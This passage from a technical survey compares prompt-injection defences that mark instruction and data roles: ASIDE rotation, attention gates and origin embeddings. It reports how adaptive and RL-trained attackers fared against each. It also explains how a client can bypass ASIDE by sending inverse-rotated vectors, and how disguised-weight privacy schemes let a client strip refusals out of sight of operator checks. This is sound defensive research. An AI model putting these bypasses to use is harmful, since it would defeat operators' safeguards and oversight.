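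Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two possible embeddings. An instruction token gets its usual row of the embedding table. A data token gets the same row rotated by 90 degrees, which the model does by swapping neighbouring numbers and changing one sign in each pair:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0). The new vector has the same length and is perpendicular to the old one, so the two roles are easy to tell apart from the first layer onwards. The model then needs ordinary instruction training to learn to use the rotated vectors. Zverev and colleagues included no attacks in this training.

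The ASIDE paper measured separation by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction only when it appears among the instructions. Compared with ordinary models that used delimiters, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). It also reduced the success of prompt injections. The table gives average percentages over six models.

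| Injection test | Delimiters only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45 | 36 |

Zverev and colleagues also showed that the rotation itself was responsible. When they used instruction embeddings for the injected text and changed nothing else, the model followed that text almost twice as often.

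The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the defence. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) used gradients to search for injections against several role-marking methods. The search succeeded 79.33% of the time against delimiters and 38.46% against ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to each data token. The paper's own method did little better than ISE, with the search succeeding 37.02% of the time.

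ASIDE has also proved hard to transfer to agents. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of ASIDE's creators, adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With no attack present, the adapted model completed 9 of 95 tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, while the original model completed 60. No injection succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the adapted model never managed to use a tool on 79 of the tasks.

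Their own method marks roles in the attention mechanism instead of in the embeddings. Each layer divides its attention among several heads, and each head learns a *gate* that multiplies the weight it gives to untrusted text. If a head pays equal attention to the user's request and an injected command, a gate of 0.1 on the command reduces the command's share from a half to one eleventh. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can summarize it.

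Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. They also tested SecAlign for comparison, the training method behind the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The table gives the highest success rate, in percent, that any trained attacker reached.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
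| GPT-OSS-20B | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

The figures in the last column may be too low. The attacker trained against the gates on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time, less often than one trained against SecAlign and then tried on the gates. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. A white-box attack that a language model refined against the gates over 50 rounds succeeded 50% of the time, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did without the gates.

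Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine the two approaches. Their model adds a learned vector to each embedding and a learned adjustment to attention, both of which depend on whether the text came from the operator, the model itself, the user or an outside source. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injections, and say the model also withstood white-box attacks aimed at it.

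### Why a learned marker is not a type

Role labels resemble types in a programming language, which prevent a program from using one kind of value where it needs another. If the language has a sound type system, this holds for every program that passes the type checker, whatever its input. Labels inside a language model are just as exact, but the model learns from examples how to respond to them. Zhang and colleagues require that external text never act as an instruction, whatever its content. They train the model towards this goal and test the result, but this does not prove that the model meets the requirement for all text.

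If a model gave untrusted tokens an attention weight of exactly zero in every head, they couldn't influence the answer, but the model also couldn't summarize an untrusted email. Shilov and colleagues tested a milder version that reduced the relative weight of untrusted text to about 4% of normal everywhere. Fewer than 0.4% of injections on AgentDojo succeeded, but the model completed only 22.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 53.6% without any defence. A useful model has to understand commands in untrusted text without obeying them, and no known rule about attention weights allows the first while preventing the second.

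Labels are weaker still against a client that sends vectors. ASIDE's rotation is public and reversible, so an attacker can apply the opposite rotation first. For example, the attacker can send (1, −3, 2, 0) as data, and the rotation turns it into the instruction embedding (3, 1, 0, 2). The attacker may not need to do this, because in the code that Zverev and colleagues published, the model rotates only the embeddings it looks up itself and leaves vectors from a caller unchanged.

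Attention gates don't have this weakness, because the label is separate from the vector, so a client can't change its label by choosing different numbers. The client can still search for vectors that work despite the gates. The tests so far have used injections made of tokens, which give an attacker much less freedom than arbitrary vectors do.

### When the client wants to hide its prompt

Running the encoder on the server requires the client to reveal its text. Some clients send embeddings to avoid this, and the better they hide the text, the less the server can check. Roopa and Roopa's attack on a privacy transform, described earlier, recovered the tokens. An operator could use the same method to filter tokens, but could also use it to read a patient's medical questions.

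Yukhimchuk and colleagues hide prompts with a secret rotation. It works because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5. After a quarter turn they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is still 5. A server can therefore compute on rotated inputs if someone has rotated the model's weights to match. Their system, ConjFormer, applies this to a whole transformer:

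1. The client downloads an open model and fine-tunes it privately.
2. It chooses secret rotations, applies them to the weights and uploads the result. It keeps the fine-tuned embedding table and the final layer, which turns the model's output into tokens.
3. For each prompt, it looks up the embeddings, rotates them and sends them to the server.
4. The server runs the rotated model and returns a rotated output. The client reverses the rotation and picks the next token.

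In symbols, the client sends xUᵀ instead of x and replaces a weight matrix W with OWUᵀ, where U and O are secret rotations. The layer then computes

xUᵀ(OWUᵀ)ᵀ = xUᵀUWᵀOᵀ = xWᵀOᵀ,

which is the original result xWᵀ, rotated by O. The middle step uses the fact that UᵀU is the identity matrix.

The main change to the architecture is a simpler normalization, because the usual kind treats each coordinate differently. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity after fine-tuning on medical abstracts rose by at most 0.4%. An attacker who compared unrotated vectors with the public embedding table had the right token in its top ten guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation, the best attack did so at most 1.3% of the time.

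Unlike encryption, this still lets the server measure the lengths of vectors and the distances between them, and detect repeated tokens. If the client did not fine-tune its embedding table, vector lengths alone would identify nearly every token.

A server without the embedding table can do little to validate its input. It can check the vectors' shape and number type, but it can't compare them with the table or convert them to text and embed them again, as token replacement requires. It also can't filter the replies, because only the client can turn them into words.

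A second design keeps the input as tokens. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, which replaces each token with another according to a secret list, so "cat" might become "seven". The client shuffles the rows of the model's embedding table to match, disguises all the weights with noise and further transformations, and uploads the disguised model. It then sends scrambled text, receives a scrambled reply and decodes it. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5%, and the attacks tested recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens.

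With AloePri, the server can still confirm that every symbol in a prompt belongs to the vocabulary, so the client can't include an arbitrary vector. But unlike a plain text prompt, the message is unreadable to any person or filter without the list.

Both designs have a larger problem for the operator: the client supplies the model, and could train away its refusals or put hostile vectors in the embedding table before disguising the weights. To notice, the server would have to match the disguised weights to the public ones, which is the kind of attack both designs try to prevent in order to protect clients from a curious server. Neither was meant to guard against a hostile client. An operator who offers either service is renting out computing power and can't enforce rules about what the model does by inspecting its inputs.

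Checking the text before the client's software disguises it would avoid the conflict, but the operator would need proof that the check had run. A trusted execution environment could provide that proof. The client would send encrypted text to an isolated program, which would decrypt it, run the filter and the model, and reveal to the operator only whether the request had passed. According to Lin and colleagues, one such system for graphics processors, PipeLLM, reduces throughput by less than 20%, but many existing data centres have older chips without the necessary hardware. Purely cryptographic methods need no special chips but are far slower. Lin and colleagues report that one, BumbleBee, takes about eight minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter model.
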